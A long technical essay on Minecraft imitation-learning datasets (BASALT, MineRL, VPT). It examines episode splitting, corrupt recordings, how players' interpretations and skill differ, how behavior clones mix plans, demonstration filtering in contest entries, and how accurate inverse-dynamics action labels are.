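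The 778 house episodes are spread over 1,399 files, so 621 files, or 44%, start partway through an episode. Treating each file as an episode and its last frame as the player's decision to stop would add 621 false endings to about 716 real ones. A network with memory would also start those 621 files with the house partly built and no input from the earlier frames.

The file names don't reliably show which files belong to the same episode. Some separate episodes share an identifier, and the times in the names of consecutive files are not always exactly five minutes apart. A few episodes lack their first five minutes, so the loading screen isn't a reliable sign of a new episode either. Milani and colleagues joined two files if they had the same identifier, the first was exactly five minutes long, and nobody pressed Escape in the first while all menus were closed. They checked the first frame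 of every resulting video and estimated that the error rate was below 1%.

The published list of episodes gives the number of frames in each, whether the player ended it with Escape, and whether a saving error left it incomplete. The number of frames also shows whether a player who failed ran out of time or died, because an episode that ended in death is shorter than the time limit.

The videos also differ in compression, which players can't see. About 88% use one variant of the H.264 format, and most of the rest use another, probably because the contractors' computers differed. Milani and colleagues point out that a network might pick up on these differences. It could, for instance, learn to associate traces of one contractor's compression with that contractor's habits, such as not quitting. The variety might instead make a network more robust. Nobody has tested either effect on these data.

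### Broken files in the older collections

Videos can also outlast their action labels outside BASALT. In an AIcrowd forum thread, *question about the minerlobtaindiamondvectorobf v0s record*, a user described a MineRL diamond recording with 145,590 video frames (about two hours) but only 11,546 actions (less than ten minutes). Another user replied that the file was probably corrupt and should be ignored.

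The MineRL software has a list of bad recordings to skip, but this one was not on it. In the same reply, the user suggested, after only a quick look at the code, that the software might no longer skip any of the listed recordings, because a later release of the data had added "v3_" to the file names and the list still had the old names.

The damage from such a file depends on the software that reads it. If the software stops at the last action, only some usable video is lost. If it fills the gap with null actions, the FindCave video with 20 seconds of labels would yield more than 3,000 frames with made-up idle labels, and the player is probably moving in some of them.

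Two recent checks of the VPT contractor recordings found few broken files. Ryu and colleagues excluded only 1% of the hours. They dropped 271 recordings, totalling 21.8 hours and all from one version of the recorder, because the cursor coordinates were malformed. The videos don't show the cursor inside menus, so it has to be added using the coordinates. Without it, a model would be trained on video in which inventory items move with no visible cause. The researchers dropped another 7.9 hours as low quality, without defining the term.

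The other check comes with a 2026 conversion of part of the same recordings to a common format. Of the 6,500 recordings selected, 1,011 (16%) were no longer available at their published addresses. Another 29 had action files with invalid text, structure or timestamps. The remaining 5,460 recordings total 418 hours. They have 30.1 million frames but only 28.2 million matching actions, so 6% of the frames have no matching action.

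Missing files are a different problem from bad play, but they mean that two teams who download "the VPT contractor data" in different years may train on different recordings. Both checks concern the files. If a player makes stone tools instead of looking for a cave, the recording is still valid, and no test of timestamps or coordinates will detect the problem.

The converted dataset also keeps each contractor's recordings together in the training, validation or test portion. If a researcher split the BASALT recordings at random instead, some of one contractor's 67 FindCave episodes would end up in training and others in the test portion. A clone that had learned this contractor's habit of continuing to explore would then predict the test recordings better, and the researcher could mistake the habit for skill. *BEDD* doesn't recommend a split, so its users have to group the recordings by player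 themselves.

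## What happens when players read the same instruction differently?

In 67 episodes, one contractor found a cave and kept exploring, ignoring a clear instruction to quit once inside. Other BASALT instructions are much looser, so two players can follow them and still record very different play.

The organisers asked for "a beautiful waterfall" without saying how high it should be or whether to reshape the mountain first. Pouring the water takes one right-click, but Milani and colleagues count between 20 and 40 in a typical waterfall episode. Right-clicking also places blocks, so many players probably built something too, either to climb or to improve the view.

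Players building houses had to match the style of the village, but the organisers said an exact copy wasn't needed and they were more interested in slight deviations. They also let players craft new blocks and level the ground.

The animal pen task has the most precise goal. The pen needs a gate and at least two animals of the same kind, with no other kind inside. But players could choose how to meet that goal. They might have to reshape the ground to fit the pen beside a house, and if a sheep wandered in with the cows, they could kill it or lead it out.

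Each instruction came with an example recording, which may have made the players' attempts more alike. Nobody has published a count of how many kinds of house or waterfall they built.

Some of the variety comes from the setting rather than from how players read the instruction. Village style depends on the surrounding landscape, and players start with materials for several kinds of village. A clone can learn to use different blocks in a desert and on a plain because the screen shows the landscape, but it is harder to learn from differences that don't correspond to anything on the screen.

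### How OpenAI changed its instructions

OpenAI's contractors worked from instructions that changed over time. The documentation of the released recordings, *Contractor Demonstrations*, lists them by version of the recording software:

| Version | Task | Main instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Free play | Play survival mode |
| 7 | Early game | Record at least half of your play in the first 30 minutes of a world |
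| 8 | House from scratch | Build a simple house in 10–15 minutes, mainly from wood, dirt and sand |
| 9 | House from given materials | Build for 10 minutes and spend most of the time placing blocks |
| 10 | Diamond pickaxe | Try to craft one in 20 minutes, without searching for villages |

Even within one version, contractors did not all work from the same instructions. They asked questions, and the answer to one contractor could change how another played. OpenAI published the main clarifications but says it can't reconstruct what each contractor had seen.

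Players could interpret the instructions for the house-from-scratch task in different ways. They were supposed to avoid stone as a building material. A clarification then allowed stone tools but warned that making them might leave too little time. Many contractors still began by making tools for about two minutes, a fifth of a ten-minute attempt.

The time limit was unclear too. The instruction mentioned 10 to 15 minutes and told players to give up at sunrise, after 20 minutes. But version 8 introduced a 10-minute timer, which sometimes cut attempts short until OpenAI fixed it in version 9.1. The recording of a player who had planned for 15 minutes could therefore end with the house half built.

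Version 9 removed the main reason for the early toolmaking by giving every player a stone axe, pickaxe and shovel. OpenAI wanted more examples of placing blocks, which seemed harder for a model to learn. But the new version also added variety, because a program chose each player's building materials at random. The published code gives 70% of players oak and 30% birch. One player in five gets no door, and one in nine gets neither stairs nor slabs, which are useful for roofs.

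Two houses from version 9 can therefore differ simply because the players had different materials. The screen normally shows only the nine items in the quick-access bar, so a clone's input may not include the materials that explain the difference. OpenAI reported how a clone changed after fine-tuning on houses built from scratch but did not compare the two versions, so the effect of the new instructions on a clone is unknown.

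Each recording's file name includes the software version and an alias for the contractor. Researchers can use these names to separate tasks and group play by person, but not to find out which clarifications each person had read.

### Different routes to the same item

In the MineRL recordings, players took different routes even when their goal was precisely defined. Guss and colleagues drew separate graphs for the tasks of getting a diamond, an iron pickaxe and cooked meat. Each point is an item, and an arrow from one item to another shows how often players obtained the second immediately after the first.

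Nearly all players share some steps, such as getting wood before a stone pickaxe, but their routes otherwise differ. Guss and colleagues found that players took longer routes to later items when the usual earlier items were unavailable. On the way to a diamond, players also make torches to see underground, although torches are not an ingredient of any tool along the way.

The graphs are good evidence that several routes exist, but they don't show why a player took one. Guss and colleagues attribute the detours to circumstances, but a player's habits could produce the same arrows. The graphs also record only one step at a time. If arrows lead from both wood and coal to torches, and from torches to both iron and stone, the graph doesn't show whether the players who came from wood went on to iron. A clone without memory similarly can't link its next step to the route it took.

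### How a clone mixes plans

A behavior-cloned agent can safely copy several ways of starting a house, because each is a good start. Problems arise later, when a choice has to fit earlier ones.

Suppose that players build in one of two styles, oak or stone, equally often, and that a house involves 10 steps at which the style matters. Every player sticks to one style throughout. A clone that has no memory and can't see what it has built gives each style a probability of 50% at every step. Its chance of sticking to one style is:

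2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512

All but one in every 512 houses mix oak and stone, although no player built such a house. Treating keys as independent causes a similar problem within a single frame, but in these houses each action is sensible on its own and only the sequence is wrong.

Real clones should do better than this. If 90% of players preferred oak, the same clone would build a consistent house in 35% of attempts. The half-built wall is also often on screen, so even a network without memory can use it to continue in the same style. The network loses that information when it turns away to fetch wood or opens its inventory, but partial information still helps a lot. A clone that matched the earlier style 95% of the time would finish a consistent house in 63% of attempts (0.95⁹).

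An agent could also avoid mixing by always taking the most probable action. If 51% of players used oak, it would use oak at every step. But an agent that followed this rule everywhere would never quit in a cave, because quitting is rarely the most probable action in any single frame.

### What memory adds

A network with memory can keep using oak after it places its first oak block, but this lowers the average loss only slightly. In the example, a clone without memory has a loss of 0.69 at each of the ten steps. With perfect memory, the loss is 0.69 at the first step and 0 at the other nine, a total reduction of 6.2. An average house episode has 7,820 frames, so the reduction is 0.0008 per frame. Training can easily fail to produce such a small improvement, even though it would raise the share of consistent houses from 1 in 512 to all of them.

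The memory also has to be long enough. The VPT model has four layers that combine information over time, and each stores the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. Information from earlier frames can reach the present by passing through several layers, but only from about 26 seconds back. An average house takes 391 seconds, so for most of the build a VPT clone has no memory of how the build started and depends on what is visible.

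The main evidence on memory from the BASALT contests comes from team Obsidian's 2021 agent. It had a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier frames forward. The agent stayed near its finished waterfall and learned to swim, which requires repeating one action over many frames. Shah and colleagues report that similarly trained networks without memory did not learn behaviour this complex, and that training on longer sequences helped most on the waterfall task.

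Swimming and staying put show that memory helps an agent continue what it was doing or recognise that it has finished. But neither involves choosing between plans, so this is not quite the same as keeping to one style. The house task would be a better test of that, but Obsidian scored only 0.15 on it. All eleven leaderboard entries, including the organisers' clone, scored between −0.12 and 0.18, so the task barely separated agents with memory from those without.

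Memory also makes it easier for a clone to copy its last action, but Obsidian deleted null actions, which probably reduced the risk that its agent would learn to stand still.

### Following one recording at a time

Another way to avoid mixing plans is to copy one player for a while. Team UniTeam did this in 2022 and came second. Malato, Leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Video PreTraining Latent Space*, describe the method, which needs no further training:

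1. Pass the recorded episodes through the VPT model, which turns each moment and the frames before it into a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. Do the same for what the agent currently sees, and find the recorded moment with the most similar numbers.
3. Copy the player's actions from that moment onwards.
4. Search again when the agent's situation and the recording have drifted too far apart, or after 128 frames.

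Within each stretch, the agent follows one person's plan, so it can't combine one player's movement with another's building. But a stretch lasts at most 6.4 seconds, so the agent would search at least 60 times in a house episode of average length, and each search could lead to a different player.

Malato and colleagues measured the distance between the agent's situation and the recording just before and just after each search. When the agent searched because 128 frames had passed, the distance fell from about 0.22 to 0.15. The old recording was still well within the limit of 0.35, but the agent usually found a closer match, so it probably often abandoned a plan that was still working.

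The new match could easily come from a different player. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, plotted the recorded moments and found that similar-looking fields and forests from different episodes lay close together. Cave scenes tended to group by episode, so the agent may keep following one recording for longer underground.

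This method's inventors don't present it as a remedy for players who disagree. The 2022 paper assumes that similar situations call for similar actions and that the recorded experts solved each situation optimally, which leaves no room for two players with different, equally good plans. The follow-up comes closest to addressing such differences when it objects that a cloned action is only optimal "in terms of expectation". But its example is an agent that must avoid an obstacle at one moment and look for a building site at another, which is a difference between situations, not players. The main reasons it gives for the method are to save computing power and to adapt to new tasks without retraining. *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024), a later version of the work, gives the same two.

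The method did work well for finding caves. In the 2024 tests, with 100 recordings, the search agent succeeded in 43% of attempts, compared with 24% to 33% for three sizes of VPT clone fine-tuned on the same recordings. The clones' results varied a lot between runs. The smallest clone succeeded in 28% of attempts, plus or minus 10 points, but in only 15% in the earlier paper.

One of these tests gives some evidence on whether following a single player helps. The researchers cut the maximum stretch from 128 frames to 32, so the agent followed each recording for at most 1.6 seconds. The success rate remained 43%. If the advantage came from sticking to one player's plan, shorter stretches should have reduced it. However, the researchers also changed how far the agent could drift before searching again, which could have hidden an effect. Finding a cave also requires much less planning than building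 a house, and they didn't run this test on the house task.

### Why the BASALT scores can't settle the question

The 2022 contest compared the search agent with a clone, a partly scripted agent and humans on all four tasks. Milani and colleagues give these scores, on the scale described earlier:

| Agent | Average | House | Animal pen | Waterfall | Cave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.34 | 2.46 | 2.42 | 2.52 |
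| Human 1 | 2.17 | 2.28 | 2.52 | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 1.11 | 0.28 | 1.21 | 0.31 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' clone | −0.32 | −0.42 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.16 | −1.14 | −1.29 | −1.80 |

UniTeam's largest advantage over the clone was on the cave, at 0.99 points, compared with 0.46 on the house. This is weak evidence that mixed plans weren't the clone's main weakness, since we would otherwise expect the largest advantage on the house, where players had the most choices to make. It is weak because an agent that can hardly place a block won't gain much from a consistent plan.

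GoUp's lead is even weaker evidence about the effect of differing interpretations. A programmer wrote the order of steps for each task, and image detectors trained on hand-labelled frames located caves, animals and building sites. A fine-tuned VPT model moved the agent around. The script keeps the agent to one plan, but the detectors and the hand-written building steps could also explain the score.

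The gap between humans and clones has the same problem. The two humans co-wrote *BEDD*, so they knew how the organisers wanted the tasks done. They may also play better than any of the agents. Their scores don't show what a clone would achieve if every contractor had understood the task the same way.

Judges may interpret the instructions differently too. In 2022 they called between 27% and 44% of comparisons a draw, depending on the task. The figure was 80% in 2021, but the judges that year were a small group of contractors rather than crowdworkers. One judge in 2022 preferred a player who had built a house, though the judge complained about the wrong type of block. Another judge might have put more weight on the blocks.

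*BEDD* helps here because Milani and colleagues asked judges about specific achievements and qualities as well as the overall winner. GoUp's agent made waterfalls at a rate closer to the human rate, but did badly on the other criteria, including choice of location and picture quality. The word "beautiful" leaves both of these to the player. But even the judges' detailed answers can't show whether an agent learned conflicting tastes or none.

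To isolate the effect of mixed plans, a researcher could label the plan in each house recording, then train two otherwise identical clones on equal amounts of data, one with a single plan and the other with a mixture, and compare how often each finishes a house in one style. The BASALT teams did not run this experiment.

### Telling the agent which plan to follow

Newer agents avoid some of the confusion by receiving a goal as an input. *Optimus-2* (2025), which describes a Minecraft agent, starts from the observation that players act with some goal in mind, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The goal g becomes part of what the network sees:

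L(θ) = Σₜ −log π_θ(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, g)

If g specifies "oak house", the clone in the earlier example can learn to choose oak at all ten steps, even without memory.

Training a goal-following agent requires a goal for each recording, and writing them all down is expensive. *GROOT-2* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that agents trained on unlabelled recordings learn varied behaviour but often struggle to follow instructions. It combines many unlabelled recordings with a smaller number of labels. Pan-4B, a goal-following Minecraft agent that Ryu and colleagues mention, learned from 500,000 hours of internet video and still needed 2,000 hours of play with recorded actions.

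A single goal also isn't enough for a long task, because the agent has to know which part to do next. *AceAction-5M* (2026), a dataset covering several 3D games, therefore labels recordings at three levels: the overall goal, the current stage and the immediate skill. This gives a model examples of when players move on to the next stage.

In *HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the network that plays sees only the current image and a short instruction. A separate vision-language model picks the next instruction, using a written record of what the agent has achieved so far. The agent scored 85% on a set of short Minecraft tasks, 20 points above the best earlier agent in the main comparison, and can make an iron pickaxe from scratch.

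Tang and colleagues also compared the full planning system with a version that moved to the next instruction after a fixed time. The full system reached its long-term goals more than twice as often. Because both versions used the same network to choose actions, this is firmer evidence than Obsidian's that keeping track of progress helps. But the full system also checks whether each step has succeeded and tries again if not, so the written record can't account for all of the improvement.

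Some AI builders don't learn from players, so they have no conflicting demonstrations to reconcile. In *MineCEraft* (2026), language models read a construction request, write a plan and turn it into commands that place the blocks. A program can grade the result against fixed rules if the request specifies the structure, but not if it asks for a beautiful waterfall.

Instructions separate players with different goals, but not players who pursue the same goal in different ways. Every BASALT house recording has the same instruction, so giving it to the clone as g would add no information. The label would also have to describe the player's style or plan. None of these Minecraft agents has a separate input for style. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as part of a wider habit in the field, where researchers usually treat differences in learned behaviour as training noise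 or poor fit.

Research on other games shows what such an input could look like. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) treats each player as a separate task and learns a list of numbers, called a style vector, for each one. Given 100 games by an unnamed player, the method identified the right person among 47,864 chess players 94% of the time, and among 2,000 players of Rocket League, a car-football game, 87% of the time. The researchers could also strengthen a chosen trait in the model's play by adjusting a vector.

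The BASALT recordings might support a similar approach. Twenty contractors made most of the 13,128 episodes, roughly 650 each, and the file names identify the contractor. A style vector for each contractor could capture lasting habits, such as always making tools first. It would not capture choices that change between episodes, such as building in oak one day and stone the next, which would need a label for each recording.

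## How much did the players' skill vary, and does it pay to train on the best?

Players also differ in skill, and a model trained to imitate them copies clumsy play as readily as good play. Guss and colleagues judged the MineRL volunteers by speed. They counted a recording as expert play if the player finished the task within the average time of players with at least five years of Minecraft experience. They conclude that most of the recordings are expert play, which would suit training methods that assume the demonstrator plays optimally.

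This result is surprisingly strong. The threshold is the veterans' average, so perhaps half of their games were slower. If most of the volunteers' recordings were shorter than that, the volunteers were at least as quick as people with five years of practice. That may be true, since anyone who installs a plugin to play on a research server is probably keen on the game, but a recording can also be short for reasons other than skill.

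### What completion time leaves out

Guss and colleagues describe their chart both as the time players took to complete each task and as the length of the recordings. If it includes unfinished attempts, some of the short times may come from players who failed early, for example by falling into lava, rather than from experts.

Unfinished attempts are common in the diamond task. The contest gives points the first time a player obtains each of twelve items, from 1 for a log to 1,024 for the diamond, which makes 1,571 in total. A player who gets everything except the diamond has 547. Scheller, Schraner and Vogel (2020), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft*, give the average score of the human demonstrations as 1,004. If that average covers the diamond recordings, it puts limits on how many of them contain a diamond:

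- at least (1,004 − 547) / 1,024 = 45%, if everyone else got all the other items;
- at most 1,004 / 1,571 = 64%, if everyone else got nothing.

So at least a third of these recordings end without the diamond.

Luck also matters, because every game starts in a new random world and diamonds are two to ten times rarer than other ores. A mediocre player who starts beside a deep cave can beat a good one who starts in a desert. Speed doesn't apply to free survival play, which has no finish.

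The MineRL recordings also include the score, the time of each reward, the number of deaths and the number of null actions, which could correct some of this. The score separates a quick success from a quick death, and the null actions help to separate a slow player from one who left the keyboard. However, the sample code in the organisers' proposal, *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019), selects only on length, keeping recordings shorter than 15,000 frames, or 12.5 minutes. It would keep the player in the lava and drop one who found a diamond after 13 minutes. The code is only meant to show how to use the software, but its filter is the easiest one to copy, and it is the wrong one for selecting skilled players.

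### How good were OpenAI's contractors?

OpenAI advertised the contractor job as needing no Minecraft experience, but Baker and colleagues call the contractors proficient. They gave some of them the hard task of starting a new world with nothing and making a diamond pickaxe within 20 minutes. Players made an iron pickaxe in 57% of attempts, found a diamond in 15% and made the diamond pickaxe in 12%. These figures may cover only the first 10 minutes, because a chart of the same items shows what players had by then.

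The averages don't show how much the contractors differed from each other. If a few experts made nearly all of the diamond pickaxes, it would make sense to favour their recordings. But if everyone succeeded about one time in eight, choosing the successful recordings would mostly select for lucky worlds. Baker and colleagues give no breakdown by player, though a researcher could produce one because the file names identify the contractors.

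An agent can surpass these players through trial and error. Baker and colleagues trained an agent to imitate players in web videos, then rewarded it for collecting items over about 1.4 million ten-minute games. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of games and found a diamond in almost 20%, but made a diamond pickaxe in only 2.5%. Rewards can provide feedback that some of the copied behavior was poor play, which imitation alone cannot.

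The pure VPT clone did far worse. In an hour of play it made 0.19 crafting tables on average, while the contractors made 5.44. It is tempting to blame the people it copied, but there are several reasons not to put the whole gap down to them:

- The clone learned from web videos. The contractors were only the yardstick, so their skill can't explain its weakness.
- A network one seventh of the size, trained on the same collection of videos, played better. It even made some wooden tools, which the larger one never did.
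- Further training on the contractors' house-building recordings raised the number of crafting tables 213-fold. The contractors may play better than people on the web, but these recordings also start in new worlds, where a player needs a table almost at once.

Crafting tables are a poor measure of skill. If the 213-fold increase applies to the 0.19 figure, the retrained clone made about 40 tables an hour, which is seven times as many as the contractors made and more than any player needs.

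### What players could see and hear

Some sensible play looks arbitrary to an agent because the player could see more detail. OpenAI's contractors played in a window of 1280 by 760 pixels. The VPT model receives 128 by 128 pixels, about one for every 59 the player saw. Baker and colleagues found that this was the smallest size at which the game's menus were still legible. Agents in the MineRL contests receive only 64 by 64. At that size, a player who walks straight towards a distant patch of coal may appear to have chosen the direction at random.

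In *Wall torches*, a thread on the AIcrowd forum, a contest participant writes that the players, unlike the agents, also had sound, could see and restore their health, and could make ladders and swords and put torches on walls. Baker and colleagues confirm that the MineRL images leave out the health display, and say that their own images keep it.

Suppose players digging a tunnel turn round once a minute, each time because they hear a zombie behind them. A clone without sound can do no better than turn round with a probability of 1 in 1,200 at each frame. It will turn as often as the players did, but at random moments, so it will usually be facing away when a zombie arrives. Removing weak players would not help, because the players were right to turn. It might make the clone worse, because good players react to more of these cues than beginners do, but that is a guess that would need to be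 tested with and without sound.

### Letting the recordings fade

Several teams in the MineRL contests tried to depend less on imperfect play. The 2019 winners gradually stopped using the recordings. *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues, 2020) describes ForgER, a more developed version of this method.

The agent learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. At first it trains only on recordings, and the loss pushes its estimate for the player's action above its estimates for all the others. Then it begins to play, and every training batch mixes recorded play with its own. The agent's own share grows with each episode:

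agent's share in episode k = min(1, k / d)

With d = 50, players' recordings make up half of the batch at episode 25 and none of it from episode 50 onwards. The method phases out all recordings at the same rate, without trying to tell good ones from bad, in the hope that the agent's own experience will be more useful for training by then.

*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the team scored 61.61 in the contest. In later tests without the contest's limits on training, Skrynnik and colleagues measured scores of 57.7 for the contest version, 74.1 for ForgER and 104.3 for a variant whose sequence of subtasks they had adjusted by hand. That variant found one diamond in 1,000 games. The contest version already phased out its recordings, so the rise from 57.7 to 104.3 doesn't measure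 the benefit of phasing them out.

Skrynnik and colleagues did test the effect of demonstration quality, though in Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. They took games played by one trained program and sorted them by score into good, middling and bad. Then they compared different speeds of forgetting with DQfD, an older method that never drops its demonstrations. The averages over ten runs showed that:

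- with good demonstrations, the agent improved markedly only after it stopped using them, but it gained nothing if it dropped them too early;
- with middling demonstrations, DQfD did better than it had with good ones, which the researchers put down to the wider range of situations they covered, though gradual forgetting still beat it;
- with bad demonstrations, which ended in crashes, faster forgetting was better.

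So the best demonstrations were not always the most useful. But a program's bad landings are a distant stand-in for a person's bad Minecraft.

Other results in the same paper suggest that forgetting helps more when the demonstrator and the agent use different controls than when the demonstrator plays badly. On three simple control problems, POfD, a rival method designed for imperfect demonstrations, beat ForgER when the demonstrations had low scores. ForgER did better when the demonstrations had high scores but the researchers had to translate them into a cruder set of actions.

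The Minecraft tests, which used human recordings, fit this pattern. When the agent had only seven actions for chopping trees, forgetting the recordings worked better than keeping them at a fixed 10% of each batch. With ten actions, which matched the players' movements more closely, the difference was insignificant. ForgER scored 62 on this task, and DQfD scored 49. None of these tests compared stronger players with weaker ones.

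### Learning only from pleasant surprises

Scheller and colleagues came third in the 2019 competition with a score of 40.80. They first trained an agent to imitate the players, using recordings picked at random regardless of skill, and then improved it with a modified form of trial and error. The ordinary form made the agent worse because it got better at early steps, such as collecting logs, but forgot later ones, which it rarely reached and which earn the most points.

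One remedy was advantage clipping. The advantage of an action is the difference between how well things went afterwards and how well the agent expected them to go. Usually a positive advantage makes the action more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Scheller and colleagues replaced every negative advantage with zero, so the agent learned only from results that beat its expectations. Another remedy, called CLEAR, penalises the agent for drifting away from how it behaved earlier. They tested each combination in three training runs:

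| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cloning only, best version | 16.2 |
| Trial and error without either remedy | 15.7 |
| With advantage clipping | 27.1 |
| With CLEAR | 37.5 |
| With both | 39.9 |

Clipping helps a lot on its own, but adding it to CLEAR raises the average by only 2.4 points, well within the variation between runs. Clipping selects among the agent's own attempts, not the players', so the table can't show whether better players would have produced a better agent.

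If anything, the success of CLEAR supports using the recordings, because CLEAR protects skills that the agent learned from players and can't yet practise. Baker and colleagues similarly found in VPT that without a penalty for drifting from the behaviour-cloned model, their agent never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

We can't tell from contest scores which treatment of the recordings is best, because the teams differed in too many other ways. At least three of the 2019 teams trained only on recordings. One came second with a score of 42.41, and another, Kanervisto and colleagues, came fifth with 17.90. That gap is wider than the one between first and second place.

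### Keeping the most common way

The winners of the 2021 contest threw recordings away. Lin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *JueWu-MC*, divided the route to a diamond into seven stages and used a filter on the stage that ends with a wooden pickaxe. It works as follows:

1. Go through each recording and list the actions that changed something, noting each action only the first time it occurs.
2. Count how many recordings produce each list.
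3. Keep the recordings with the most common list and discard the rest.
4. Split the remainder into ten parts, train a clone on each, and let the ten clones vote on every action.

The filter selects for agreement with the most common order of steps, not for skill. If one player makes sticks before the crafting table and another makes the table first, both get their pickaxe, but the filter keeps only the more common order. A weak player who follows that order stays in the data, and so does one who makes three tables by mistake, because repeats don't count. This is a reasonable way to stop a cloned agent from mixing plans in a short crafting sequence, but it would be a poor way to find the best players, whose methods may be unusual.

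JueWu-MC scored 76.97, while the runner-up scored 22.97. The 2019 scores are not comparable, because the later contests disguised the meaning of the actions. Once JueWu-MC had reached the filtered stage, it completed that stage in 96% of attempts, against 78.6% for the 2020 winner, which differed in many other ways. When Lin and colleagues removed the filter and the voting together, the overall score fell. They didn't remove each separately, so the benefit could come entirely from the voting.

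They skipped the filter on another crafting stage. The recordings left only three kinds of action to choose from, and choosing among them at random worked about as well as cloning.

### Training on experts alone

Guss and colleagues trained their clones only on recordings they classed as expert. On the tree-chopping task, the clone collected an average of 43.9 logs in its best run of 100 games, with a standard deviation of 31.5, while the median player collected all 64. On a task that rewarded it only for reaching a distant goal on foot, the clone scored 4 out of 100, while the median player scored 100. Training on expert recordings was not enough to match the median player, but they did not train a second clone on the slower players, so it is unknown whether choosing the experts helped.

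The contest teams did not make that comparison either, and the answer isn't obvious. Keeping only the diamond recordings in which the player succeeds would discard between 36% and 55% of them, including long stretches of competent digging by unlucky players. It could also remove the mistakes and recoveries that an agent needs to learn from. Any gain would have to be large to be detectable, because a clone's score can depend heavily on when training stops.

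## How accurate are action labels written by a model?

Choosing good players doesn't help much if their actions are labeled with the wrong keys. Most of the VPT data run this risk because the web videos have pseudo-labels, which are actions predicted by an inverse dynamics model (IDM). Baker and colleagues trained their best IDM on 1,962 hours of contractor play, for which they had the true keys.

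### From frames to keys

The IDM labels a video in overlapping windows:

1. It takes in 128 consecutive frames, or 6.4 seconds of play, each shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels.
2. Its first layer combines each frame with the two before it and the two after it, which lets it pick up movement. Baker and colleagues found this layer extremely important.
3. Later layers let each frame draw on all the others in the window, including those that come after it.
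4. For every frame, the IDM estimates whether each of 20 keys and buttons is down, and picks one of 11 mouse movements along each axis.
5. The labelling program keeps the answers for the middle 64 frames, discards the rest and moves the window along by 64 frames.

The IDM has no later frames to use when it labels the last frame in a window, so it has no advantage there over a behavioral cloning model. The program keeps only labels for frames with about 1.6 seconds of video on either side, except at the very start and end of a video.

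The IDM predicts each key separately, so like the early VPT clones, it can output a combination of keys that nobody pressed. This should happen less often than with a clone, because the IDM also uses later frames, which usually show which keys the player pressed.

### Why looking back is easier

A clone and an IDM estimate the same action from different evidence:

clone: π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

IDM: p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, …, o_T)

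Here o_T is the last frame available. Suppose a player comes to a fork in a cave, where players go left as often as right. Even a perfect clone can only assign each direction a 50% probability. If this player goes left, the next few frames show the view swinging left, and the IDM only has to recognise that swing, not model what players want.

*On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) gives two reasons why IDMs learn from less data than clones. The rule that links an action to its visible result tends to be simpler than the rule behind an expert's choices, and the action is often less random once the result is known. In VPT, Baker and colleagues found their IDM to be about a hundred times more data-efficient than a clone trained on the same recordings.

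Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *D2E*, measured how much the later frames contribute. They trained an IDM on 259 hours of recorded play from 20 games, including 10 hours of Minecraft, and varied how far it could see past the action. Its Minecraft results were:

| Video visible after the action | Key events correct | Correlation, horizontal mouse movement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | −0.02 |
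| 50 ms (one frame) | 35% | 0.66 |
| 100 ms | 61% | 0.80 |
| 150 ms | 74% | 0.85 |
| 200 ms | 75% | 0.91 |

When the model was given no later frames, its predicted mouse movements were unrelated to the real ones. Choi and colleagues used 100 ms of later frames in all their other experiments because the averages over six games changed little beyond that. In Minecraft, however, another 50 ms would have added 13 points to the key score, so their Minecraft labels are probably less accurate than they could have been.

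### What the two accuracy figures measure

On contractor recordings that it had not trained on, OpenAI's IDM reached a keypress accuracy of 90.6% and an R² of 0.97 for mouse movement. R² compares the model's errors with the natural spread of the movements:

R² = 1 − Σ(mₜ − m̂ₜ)² / Σ(mₜ − m̄)²

Here mₜ is the true movement at frame t, m̂ₜ is the predicted one and m̄ is the average movement. Perfect predictions score 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0.

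A score of 0.97 is high, but R² uses squares, so large movements affect it far more than small ones. Suppose half of a player's movements are sweeping turns of 100 pixels and half are fine adjustments of 5 pixels, in either direction. An IDM that got every sweep right but predicted no movement for every fine adjustment would still have an R² of 0.998. Fine adjustments matter in the inventory screen, where the player has to put the cursor on the right slot.

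Baker and colleagues report a keypress accuracy of 90.6% but don't define the measure. It probably counts a frame as correct only if every key is right, or leaves out some of the easy cases. It can hardly be an average over all 20 keys and buttons, because a model that always answered "not pressed" would then score above 90.6% unless players held down an average of nearly two keys per frame. In the part of the recordings that Wang and colleagues used, players press nothing in more than half of the frames.

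A single accuracy figure for all keys can also hide failures on rare ones. Players switch between quick-access bar items in about 0.3% of frames, so an IDM that missed every switch would lose only about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier research on these grounds in *Pixels to Keys*. They scored each action separately in the racing game Trackmania, and traced the ambiguous cases to camera motion, delayed effects and rarely pressed keys. Giving the model a map of how each part of the picture moves was one factor that affected accuracy.

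Some keypresses have no visible effect on the screen. For example, a Minecraft player who walks into a wall may keep holding the forward key even though nothing on the screen moves.

### The 60 frames it takes to get a log

If the IDM had a 90.6% chance of labelling each frame of this long attack correctly, and its errors were independent, the chance of getting all 60 right would be:

0.906⁶⁰ = 0.003

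Only 0.3% of logs would have flawless labels, and the average log would have between five and six wrong ones.

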